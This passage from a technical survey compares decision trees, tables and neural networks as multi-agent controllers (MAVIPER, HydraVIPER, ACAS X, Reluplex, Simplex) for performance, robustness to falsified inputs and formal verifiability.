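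Physical limits can also keep an agent from following the rule. In the example, the agent at 11 moves to 12 in one step, but a drone may not be able to change its speed that quickly. Under Tekriwal and colleagues' definition, an agent that deviates from the rule even once counts as malicious, so a few slow drones could push the number of malicious agents above the limit F. A designer can make the changes smaller by giving each agent's own value more weight, which the theorem allows. Momentum requires a different analysis, and LeBlanc and Koutsoukos's *Resilient Synchronization in Robust Networked Multi-Agent Systems* studies agents with their own linear dynamics.

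For drones and vehicles, the theorem's most important limitation is that it doesn't cover collisions. Agreeing on a speed or heading does not keep two drones apart, and if drones agreed perfectly on a position, they would all be in the same place. W-MSR would not stop the GPS attack on swarms either, because a drone needs to know where a particular neighbour is to avoid hitting it, and it can't work that out from an average of the other drones' positions. If it discards the neighbour's position as an extreme value, it may fly into that neighbour.

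## Performance and resistance to attack of trees and networks

We can't compare the attack results for networks with those for hand-written rules, because the controllers did different jobs. A tree distilled from a network does the same job as the network, so they should be easier to compare. Performance also matters, because a tree that does the job badly isn't a real alternative to the network, even if it is hard to attack.

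### Growing a team's trees together

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang et al., 2022) extends VIPER, which distils one network into one tree, to teams of agents. Its simpler method, IVIPER, distils each agent separately while the others still run their networks, so no tree is trained alongside another tree. Suppose drones A and B have to cover two targets. IVIPER trains B's tree alongside A's network, which always picks the right target. A's tree sometimes picks the wrong one, and B's tree has not been trained to cover the target that A leaves.

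MAVIPER trains all the trees at once, in rounds:

1. It runs the current trees together and records what each agent's network would have done in every state.
2. For each agent, it favours training examples in which that agent's worst action would cost a lot, averaged over everything the other agents might do.
3. It adds one level to the first agent's tree, then one to the second agent's, and so on until all the trees reach their maximum depth.
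4. Before it chooses the tests for a new level, it predicts what each agent's finished tree will do in every example. It drops an example if too few trees would copy their networks. In a team of three, at least two must do so.

The last step exists because one agent's correct action is often useless if the others get theirs wrong. With this step, a small tree's few tests go to states in which the whole team can succeed.

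In one test game, two defenders guard two targets, only one of which is real. The defenders know which one, but the single adversary does not. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at the same time, and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the real one, so both sides can succeed in the same run. Milani and colleagues tested each team against five kinds of adversary. The trees had a depth of 4, which allows at most 15 tests.

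| Adversary | MAVIPER defenders succeed | Neural defenders succeed | Adversary succeeds against MAVIPER | Adversary succeeds against networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIPER tree | 76% | 93% | 42% | 40% |
| IVIPER tree | 78% | 92% | 39% | 43% |
| Tree from plain imitation | 79% | 92% | 40% | 46% |
| Tree fitted to reward estimates | 77% | 79% | 7% | 8% |
| Network | 76% | 90% | 71% | 62% |

On average, the MAVIPER trees succeeded in 77% of runs and the networks in 89%. Defenders trained with IVIPER succeeded in only 33%, so joint training matters a lot in this game. MAVIPER seems to do better than IVIPER because each of its defenders reacts mostly to a different target, while both IVIPER defenders react mainly to the real one.

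An adversary that guesses has a 50% chance of choosing the real target. Only the neural adversary did better, presumably by watching how the defenders moved. Defenders controlled by trees revealed more about the real target than those controlled by networks.

### Reading the predator-prey results

In the second game, two slow predators chase two faster prey, and the score is the number of times they touch per run. A high score can therefore mean good predators or bad prey. These are the results for MAVIPER trees and networks:

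| | MAVIPER prey | Neural prey | Average over five kinds of prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIPER predators | 2.28 | 1.37 | 2.51 |
| Neural predators | 2.78 | 2.54 | 3.90 |
| Average over five kinds of predator | 1.76 | 1.11 | |

The performance lost by using trees instead of neural networks depends on the opponent. Neural predators touched tree prey only 9% more often than they touched neural prey, but tree predators touched tree prey 66% more often. Against neural prey, tree predators scored just over half as much as neural predators.

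In Milani and colleagues' own results, MAVIPER's prey ranked third of the four kinds of tree prey against predators trained by plain imitation and last against predators fitted to reward estimates, although the paper states that they were best or second best against every type of predator. MAVIPER's good average comes mostly from the games against neural predators, which touched its prey 2.78 times per run, compared with 3.36 to 5.82 times for the other tree prey.

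In the paper's more favourable main result, a team keeps more than 75% of its original performance in all three test games when a single agent switches to a MAVIPER tree of depth 6. This did not hold for the predators when the whole team used trees, although their trees were also shallower. To verify a team of trees, an engineer has to replace every network, so the result for the whole team is the relevant one.

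### Traffic signals on a limited budget

MAVIPER is slow to train, taking almost six hours to produce the trees for a game in which three agents have to cover three targets. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues reduced this to under four minutes with a method called HydraVIPER. It builds one set of training examples for the whole team, favouring states in which the worst joint action would harm the team most, and then trains each tree separately.

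HydraVIPER also rations its simulated runs. In each training round, it collects only enough new runs to replace the examples in which the choice of action hardly matters. This saves runs for later rounds, when the trees are better and visit the states they will meet in use. To pick the best of the 100 sets of trees it has trained, it gives the next test run to the set with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(c ln B / n)

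where B is the total number of test runs, n is the number this set has had, and c is a constant. Sets that have done well or had few tests get more runs, and clearly bad ones get hardly any.

Chen, Milani and colleagues tested the method on two of the games and on simulated traffic in Cologne and Ingolstadt, where each agent controls the signals at one junction. All the trees had a depth of 4.

| Task | Network | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HydraVIPER | HydraVIPER, small budget |
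|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover three targets (penalty, lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 | 144.8 |
| Guard two targets (reward, higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions (queue, lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 junctions (queue, lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 21.9 |

The small budget was a fifth of the usual number of runs for the games and a tenth for traffic. On traffic, small trees performed no worse than the networks they imitated. In Ingolstadt, the queue was 14% shorter with the trees, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty. The trees also did better in Cologne, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

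The student trees can outperform their teacher networks here partly because HydraVIPER chooses the best of 100 sets of trees by their actual results. The networks may also have been poor teachers. Chen, Milani and colleagues did not compare either kind of controller with a fixed timetable or a hand-written signal rule, so we don't know how good the networks were.

Seven junctions is a small team for traffic research, where simulations can have hundreds. The search for the worst joint action becomes computationally demanding as the team grows, and in Ingolstadt there were 1,944 combinations to check. Dividing the junctions into two groups reduced the number of combinations to 72 and shortened training by up to 47%, with similar queues.

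### A bound on the lost reward

These methods measure a tree's loss of reward only after training. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, try to bound it in advance. A tree takes the same action for every observation in a leaf, so it loses reward when observations that call for different actions end up together. Suppose a leaf contains two equally common observations:

| | Value of braking | Value of keeping speed |
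|---|---|---|
| Car ahead is near | 10 | 0 |
| Car ahead is far | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 9.5 | 5 |

A controller that could tell them apart would earn 10 each time. The tree has to pick one action for both, so it brakes and earns 9.5 on average. The loss is the average of the best values minus the best average value.

RGMDT therefore groups observations whose lists of action values are similar. It measures similarity by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. If ε is the average distance within the groups, L the number of leaves, n the number of agents and Q the size of the largest list, the bound is

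lost reward ≤ constant × √(ε / (log₂(L + 1) − 1)) × n × Q

The constant is unknown, so an engineer can't calculate a guaranteed loss from the bound. The paper's discussion of the results also gives a form of the bound in which the tree's depth multiplies ε instead of dividing it, so the two forms are inconsistent about whether a deeper tree with the same ε could lose more or less. One of the supporting lemmas, that cosine distance satisfies the usual rules for a distance, is also wrong. For lists at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two shorter steps add up to only 0.59. The outlined proof of the bound does not seem to rely on this lemma. It seems best to treat the bound as motivation for the training method.

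Two RGMDT agents completed a target-chasing task with only two leaves per tree, and none of the competing methods did. With four leaves per tree, three RGMDT agents completed the task, which the competing methods again failed to do, and RGMDT's reward was close to that of the networks.

However, an RGMDT tree compares a weighted sum of all its inputs with a threshold, which is harder to read than a test of one input. When Chen, Mei and colleagues replaced these sums with single-input tests, the average reward fell from 42 to 26 and the team no longer completed the task. Oddly, on the simulated hopper, RGMDT with 64 nodes scored 777 after training on 80,000 samples but only 459 after training on 800,000, slightly below an ordinary single tree.

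Weighted tests and formulas in the leaves also help single controllers. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains trees directly, without a neural teacher. Each leaf contains a short linear formula for steering or acceleration. The paper reports that in driving tasks these trees matched other controllers or beat them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the networks. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) distils networks into rules with both weighted tests and linear formulas, and reports strong performance on nine control tasks.

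### Attacking a tree without a gradient

Gradient-based attacks fail on an ordinary tree because the gradient is zero within each leaf, where the action is constant, and undefined at thresholds, where the action jumps. Testing only with these attacks would therefore make any such tree appear perfectly robust.

But an attacker who can read the tree does not need a gradient, because the linear-time check from the section on theory finds the smallest successful error. Keeping the tree secret helps only a little if the attacker can test it. If the threshold for braking lies between 0 and 100 metres, ten queries can locate it to within 10 centimetres, because each can halve the remaining range. A larger tree takes more queries, since its thresholds on one input can depend on the values of others.

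The traffic trees are vulnerable in the same way. One Ingolstadt tree first checks whether more than 1.5 cars are waiting to turn left from a side street. If one car is waiting, an attacker can send the decision down the other branch by adding one false car to the count. Whether the lights change then depends on the remaining tests, which the attacker can also read.

Weighted tests give the attacker another option. Suppose a car brakes if

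distance − 3 × closing speed ≤ 10

Suppose a test in the tree compares distance − 3 × closing speed with a threshold of 10. At a distance of 34 and a closing speed of 7, the left side is 13. An attacker could reach the threshold by lowering the distance reading by 3 or raising the speed reading by 1, but lowering the distance and raising the speed by 0.75 each is also enough. For any such test, the smallest error per input that reaches the threshold is the difference between the two sides divided by the sum of the absolute weights. With several such tests, the attacker can solve one small linear program for each leaf, which is still quick.

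Trees with formulas in their leaves have a gradient. If a leaf sets the acceleration to 0.1 × (distance − 30), each metre of error in the distance changes the acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared. Because even a small error changes the action, Paleja and colleagues look for the smallest error that pushes the action outside a permitted range.

For ensembles, exact attacks are harder to compute but often feasible. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* formulated the search for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification as a mixed-integer linear program. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025), exact answers are generally possible for tree models, despite the computation required, but not for the best current neural networks.

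One advantage of a small tree is that each decision depends on few inputs. At a depth of 4, it depends on at most four, so falsifying any other input can't change the decision. The engineer can list the inputs that matter and protect those sensors. A network usually combines all its inputs, which gives an attacker more places to interfere, but correct readings may also outweigh a false one.

### Choosing splits for the worst case

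Ordinary training places a threshold where it best separates the examples, even if many lie close to it. Robust training counts the errors that would occur in the worst case if an attacker could shift each example by up to a fixed amount. Suppose the correct action is to brake at 20, 24, 28 and 29 metres and to keep speed at 31, 36, 40 and 44 metres, and the distance reading can be wrong by up to 2 metres.

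| Brake if distance is at most | Errors without an attack | Errors in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0 | 2 (at 29 and 31) |
| 33.5 m | 1 (at 31) | 1 (at 31) |

Ordinary training would choose 30 and robust training 33.5. With robust training, the car brakes unnecessarily at 31 metres, but no allowed error can stop it from braking at 29.

The methods differ mainly in how they compute the worst case for each possible split. Groot, one of the fastest, finds it in constant time. Treant minimises the loss step by step, which takes much longer. Robust boosting applies the same worst-case approach to ensembles that add up scores. A simple alternative is to add random noise to the training data.

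Gerlach and colleagues compared such methods on six classification datasets. They tried to choose the size of the attack so that it would succeed on about 10% of the examples that an ordinary random forest (an ensemble of trees that vote) classifies correctly. Each cell gives the accuracy without an attack, followed by the share of examples that no allowed error can change. (They call this share adversarial accuracy.)

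| Data | Ordinary forest | Groot forest | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.78 |
| Malware | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Radar signals | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Wine | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.83 |
| Credit | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Income | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.85 |

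The fraud result shows that tree models are not inherently resistant to attack. Errors of at most 0.00015 per input reduced the ordinary forest's score from 0.77 to 0.10, much more than the intended tenth. Robust training removed almost all of this weakness on the fraud data but made little difference on the last three datasets. In most cases it reduced accuracy little or not at all, whereas hardening often slowed the simulated robots considerably.

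High robustness can be misleading. An attack can't change the output of a model that always gives the same answer, such as a car controller that always brakes. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted models moved towards giving a constant answer on the fraud data.

They also found that forests of deeper trees were vulnerable to smaller errors on three of the four datasets they show, while the number of trees had little effect. This is a concern for distillation, because engineers often make trees deeper to increase fidelity.

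Forests trained for robustness with Groot took about as long to verify as ordinary ones, and 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Robust boosting took much longer to train (47 minutes on the fraud data, compared with 2.5 seconds for Groot), but its models were usually quicker to verify. Some of the differences between the tree methods may come from the depth and number of trees, which Gerlach and colleagues tuned separately for each method. Unlike with the Groot forests, robust training made the neural controller for the ARCH-COMP navigation task much faster to verify.

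Almost all of this evidence on robust training comes from classification, where examples are independent and all errors usually count the same. In control, a wrong action also changes the next state, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. VIPER's weights measure how serious a mistake would be, and robust splitting measures the risk that a decision will change, so combining them seems a promising way to train controllers.

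### What a direct test would need

A direct test would take a tree and a network with similar reward on the same task and attack both as strongly as possible. None of the studies above does this. The games in which two defenders guard two targets come closest, because both kinds of defender faced the same adversaries. The attack succeeded in 40% of runs against each kind of defender, averaged over the five adversaries. The neural adversary succeeded more often against the trees than against the networks, but it had presumably trained alongside the neural defenders, which could have helped either it or them. The trees were also worse at the task to begin with.

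Milani and colleagues ran a stronger attack on the trees by freezing a team and training a new neural opponent against it, much as Gleave and colleagues trained their hostile robots. MAVIPER's defenders were the least exploitable of the tree teams at every depth, but the published comparison covers only trees. Running the same attack on the neural defenders would have allowed a direct comparison between trees and networks.

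Even then, exploitability could be misleading, because Milani and colleagues define it as how much the new adversary gains over the old one. The old adversary succeeded in 71% of runs against the trees and 62% against the networks. If the new one succeeded in 80% against both, the exploitability would be 9 percentage points for the trees and 18 for the networks, although both would be equally easy to beat.

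The indirect evidence also doesn't show how often a controller comes close to a threshold during a run, or how much a changed action worsens performance when it does. A tree with 15 tests has few thresholds, but a traffic signal might be near one of them most of the time. We don't know whether a distilled tree inherits its teacher's weaknesses, because it copies the teacher's decisions in ordinary runs and a hostile agent deliberately creates unusual ones.

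The traffic controllers of Chen, Milani and colleagues would be a good place to start, because their trees and networks perform about equally well. A tester could let an attacker add one or two false cars to the queues at one junction and measure the delay across all seven junctions. Because the queues are whole numbers, the tester could try every allowed false count on both controllers for each decision. Using an exact attack on the trees but an approximate one on the networks would make the trees look weaker than they are, and this method would avoid that. Finding the most damaging sequence of false counts over a whole run would still require a learned attacker, tuned equally for both kinds of controller.

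## Aircraft collision avoidance as a table and as a network

Aircraft collision avoidance has a longer record of being implemented in different representations than any other multi-agent safety task. Engineers have built it as hand-written rules, a large table of numbers and neural networks.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) uses rules to tell pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines to estimate the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it models a climb and a descent, picks the direction that gives more separation, and then picks the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough separation. These steps are easy to read, but the full logic adds many special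 rules for sensor noise, pilots' reactions and encounters with several aircraft.

The rules also depended on pilots following the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew descended on an air traffic controller's instruction, although TCAS advised them to climb. The other crew descended as TCAS advised, and the logic did not reverse that advice. Engineers later changed the rules to cover this situation.

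ACAS X, the planned successor, replaces the rules with a table. Johns Hopkins APL's *ACAS X* lists the US Federal Aviation Administration, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the MITRE Corporation among the system's developers. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* describes several variants, including ACAS Xa for commercial planes and ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft.

These systems are at different stages of adoption. More than 25,000 aircraft have TCAS, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). ACAS Xa has become an international standard, according to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019). ACAS Xu flew on a NASA test aircraft in 2014. The neural networks are research prototypes, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes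 the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics as unprecedented.

### How dynamic programming fills the table

The developers of ACAS X specify how aircraft are likely to move and how heavily to penalize each outcome, and an algorithm computes the best advice for every situation. In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 100 and an alert a penalty of 1. Without an alert, the aircraft has a 50% chance of keeping its height relative to the intruder, a 25% chance of drifting up one level and a 25% chance of drifting down one. If told to climb, it has an 80% chance of rising one level, a 10% chance of staying at the same level and a 10% chance of rising two.

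The algorithm starts at the moment the aircraft meet and works backwards. One step before, an aircraft level with the intruder has an expected cost of 0.5 × 100 = 50 if it waits, and 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 if it climbs. The algorithm stores these scores and uses the better one, 11, to calculate the scores for the step before. In general,

Q(s, a) = cost of a in s + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest Q in s′)

where s is the current state, a the advice, and the sum covers every possible next state s′. This gives the following advice and expected costs:

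| Aircraft's position | 3 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels above | wait, 0.40 | wait, 0.25 | wait, 0 |
| 1 level above | climb, 1.31 | climb, 1.10 | climb, 1 |
| Level with intruder | wait, 2.00 | climb, 2.90 | climb, 11 |

Three steps before the aircraft meet, the controlled aircraft should climb if it is one level above the intruder but wait if it is at the same height, because their relative height may soon change and make the right direction clearer. Kochenderfer and colleagues report the same pattern in a simplified version of the real problem. The pattern surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because the TCAS rules do not delay alerts in this way.

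An early version of the real calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In simulation, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. However, it gave over a third more alerts to aircraft approaching parallel runways, a situation the developers had not included in their model.

### In what sense the table is transparent

Anyone with the table can follow a single decision by looking up the situation and comparing the scores, but the whole table is too large to read. One version, run 13, stores scores for over 648 billion combinations of inputs. Engineers therefore plot slices of the table, varying two inputs and fixing the rest.

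A score also doesn't show why one piece of advice is better, because it averages over everything that might happen later. People can read the assumptions behind the table, such as the penalty for an alert compared with that for a collision. In this respect the table resembles the trees with thousands of tests that Farooq and Iqbal distilled. However, a computer can go through every stored entry, which is an advantage for verification.

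### Safe regions and the table's advice

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, did this for run 13, which gives only vertical advice. They first worked out when each piece of advice prevents a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The intruder is at the same height, also level, and approaching head-on at 800 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more, so t seconds later the aircraft has climbed at least

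25t − 39 feet

once it has reached the required speed. It is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. The advice is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 5,000 feet away (500 feet plus the distance it covers in that time). If the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and stays level until then, the distance rises to about 9,000 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues proved such regions safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, for all values of the speeds, accelerations and reaction times in their model. No near collision occurs as long as each new piece of advice falls within its own safe region. One can therefore check the current state instead of analyzing the whole encounter, much as with the braking condition of Loos and colleagues. The proof assumes that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed and that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed.

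They then compared the regions with the table, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. Of the 196 billion states in which no advice was yet in force, about 15 billion conflicted with the proof because the table's advice failed the condition when another option would have passed.

Most of these conflicts are less serious than they seem, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition, which accepts advice if a later correction can still guarantee safety. The table's advice failed this condition in between 32 million and 899 million of the 648 billion states (at most 0.14%), depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. In a further 11 to 14 billion states, none of the available advice met the condition, so these are not counted as errors in the table.

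Two examples show what can go wrong. In the first, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and an intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 1,500. If both continue, the climbing aircraft will be about 560 feet above the intruder when they pass in 20 seconds. The table advises the climbing aircraft not to climb. If its pilot levels off immediately, the two will pass about 30 feet apart. A later correction could still prevent this. The developers had found the same problem in simulations and were already addressing it.

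In the other example, later advice can't help. The aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent the system can request later is 2,500 feet per minute, so the intruder still catches up. Advice to climb would have been safe.

The table may still be safe in a state where it conflicts with the conditions, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. The share of states with conflicts also doesn't measure how often such encounters occur in flight. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a test rather than a verification because it covers only the stored states, and ACAS X interpolates between them. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) continued the formal work on ACAS X in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance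 Games in ACAS X*, which models encounters as games.

### Compressing a table into 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises turns instead of climbs. It can tell the aircraft to turn left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or report "clear of conflict". Its developers used dynamic programming to compute a table of scores for these five advisories in each state, and the table took up hundreds of gigabytes. They removed entries where the scores changed smoothly, but the remaining 120 million states still took up over 2 gigabytes. Older certified avionics can hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

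Julian and colleagues compared a network with decision trees, which they considered the best alternative. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of states, while a single 2.4-megabyte network did so in only 2%. This is strong evidence that networks suit this task better, but the training methods differed. The trees were fitted to the scores, while the network's training also penalised errors that could change which advice scored best. Without that penalty, a network preserved only 72% to 74% of the turn advice, compared with 90% to 94% with it. The trees might also have improved with a similar change.

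The network was 50 times slower than the table, and the system may have to handle up to 30 intruders every second. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a separate small network for each combination of the five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Only one network runs for each state, so the system became slightly faster than the table. The 45 networks together still use about a thousandth of the table's memory.

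The first set of 45 networks had 1,846 near collisions in 10 million simulated encounters, compared with 1,472 for the table. This was partly because the networks responded too little to the penalties that designers add to the table's scores to tune it. After two changes to the training, the number fell to 1,451. The networks also gave fewer alerts than the table but reversed their advice slightly more often.

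### What Reluplex proved about the networks

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of a prototype set of 45 networks. Some properties apply to most of the networks and others to only one. These are six of them:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
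| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout | |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: continue it or "clear of conflict" | false for 1 | 11 hours |

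Two results were negative. Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 violations of the second property because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row showed that the network disagreed with the table, so they planned to retrain it. The proofs depend on floating-point arithmetic, which does not guarantee soundness, although Reluplex monitors rounding errors.

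These networks remain a common test for verification tools, including in the 2025 competition and in *MUC-G4* (2025). The limit on which properties Reluplex can check is a more lasting problem than its speed. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the method handles only properties that can be expressed as linear combinations of variables. The method would still improve on testing, according to the white paper, and aviation authorities already accept formal methods for verifying software.

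### From single answers to whole encounters

Suppose a network always advises a strong turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but alternates between left and right every second. Each turn undoes the previous one, so the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder, even though the network satisfies the property "always turn" in every state. Advice can also be correct but come too late. For these reasons, Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks".

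They analysed the closed loop for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two smaller systems inspired by ACAS X. Using reachability analysis, they proved both systems safe within stated limits on the aircraft's motion, and showed how to include pilot delays and sensor errors in the analysis. The systems are simplified, however. The VerticalCAS proof assumes that the intruder flies level, and in HorizontalCAS both aircraft have fixed speeds.

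Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks over their full range of speeds. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. It divides all near-collision states into small sets.
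2. For each set and each possible turn, it calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. It rounds those earlier states to a grid, runs the networks on them, and keeps the states in which the networks would have advised that turn.
4. It repeats this until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is where the system switches on.

If no states remain, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If the search reaches the outer limit, it has found a possible collision. Bak and Tran then replay it with the original networks and no rounding.

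The search usually found real collisions within a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but it is too late to avoid a collision. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles represent the same direction, but the network receives them as very different inputs.

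Random testing would probably have missed many such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude. Across 150 million encounters, they found none in which the aircraft protected by the networks was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but their own method found one at 882 feet per second.

They did prove, in 32 minutes, that the rounded system is safe when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof checks for near collisions only once per second, and at these speeds two aircraft could pass within 500 feet of each other between checks. The proof also doesn't apply to the original networks, but an engineer could address this by rounding the inputs in flight as well. The networks would then act as a table again, with a finite list of inputs to check, but they wouldn't need the memory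 to store all the answers.

Bak and Tran did not test the ACAS Xu table, so their results do not show that the network is less safe than the table. The table may fail in some of the same encounters, especially those in which the system switches on too late. Bak and Tran's method only requires running the controller, so it should also work on the table, and the comparison would be useful.

The analyses so far also determine only whether a collision is possible. With unpredictable pilots, one may be possible even if its probability is tiny. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead calculate an upper bound on the probability. They divide the states into cells and use a network verifier to find every piece of advice the network could give anywhere in each cell. Then they work backwards, as in the calculation of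 the table, but with collision probabilities instead of costs. If a cell allows two pieces of advice with risks of 0.1% and 1%, they assign it the higher risk. Splitting such cells tightens the bound. They tested the method on networks loosely inspired by ACAS X.

### Several aircraft and false positions

These proofs and closed-loop analyses cover one protected aircraft and one intruder. With several intruders, ACAS Xu calculates the scores for each one separately and either adds them up or considers only the worst intruder. Julian and colleagues simulated ten aircraft that all used the networks, and none came within 5,564 feet of another. But this was a single scenario, and the combined score can be too optimistic when avoiding one aircraft limits the options for avoiding another, because each score is calculated as if later advice will respond only to that one intruder.

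Two aircraft that both carry collision avoidance systems also have to choose compatible manoeuvres. Under TCAS, an aircraft that climbs sends the other a message not to climb. If both choose the same direction at once, the one with the higher identification number reverses. Kochenderfer and colleagues planned to keep this rule in the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, so the table would not replace every hand-written rule.

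The effect of false position reports depends partly on the collision avoidance system's sensors. TCAS measures the distance to an intruder by timing its reply to a radio signal, but takes the intruder's altitude from the content of the reply. ACAS X can also use the GPS positions that aircraft broadcast, which lets small aircraft use it without expensive equipment. Unless the system checks these positions against another sensor, an attacker could falsify the horizontal position as well as the altitude.

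A proof that allows any sensor error up to a limit also covers an attacker who stays within that limit, but a false broadcast could give a position that is miles off. In the invented example, an aircraft that is level with the intruder one step before they meet should climb, at an expected cost of 11. If a false report places the intruder two levels lower, the table's advice is to wait, and the expected cost rises to 50. A network that copies the table perfectly would give the same advice, so replacing the table with a network doesn't remove this weakness.

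## Neural controllers guarded by a verified rule

An engineer who can't prove a neural controller safe can still let it run the system if a much simpler, verified guard overrides it when necessary to prevent harm. The safety proof covers only the guard and the physics, so it holds whatever the network does.

### Switching to a backup

The Simplex architecture has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, a backup controller proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. The module checks that the next state is recoverable, which means that the backup could keep the system safe from there on. Checking only for collisions isn't enough, because a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 30 metres per second hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time. If the next state isn't recoverable, the backup takes over until there is enough room to hand control back.

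Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for a proven backup. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with it.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the system would stay safe forever, for example because all aircraft end up flying apart.
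4. If the module rejects the sequence or runs out of time, it continues with the last sequence it accepted.

If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, even if both controllers are faulty. But the proof needs an accurate model of the physics.

In the main test, simulated F-16s flew towards each other across a circle. The advanced controller was an autopilot that flew straight across, and the unverified backup was a set of ACAS Xu networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

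| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks without checks | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were already safe, but they turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. The checks may be too slow for large groups. A laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the next decision is due after two seconds. The aircraft would stay safe by following their stored plans but would rarely get new ones.

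### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield lists the safe actions for every state and leaves the choice among them to the network. Suppose a vehicle approaches a parked one on a row of cells. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves that many cells. A computer works backwards from the collisions. It marks every state in which all actions lead to a collision or to a state it has already marked, and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked states are safe:

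| Speed | Smallest safe distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 |

At a distance of 3 cells and a speed of 2, the vehicle could keep its speed without crashing at this step. But it would then be one cell away, and even braking to speed 1 would cause a collision at the next step. The shield therefore allows only braking. At a distance of 4 cells, it also allows the vehicle to keep its speed, but not to accelerate.

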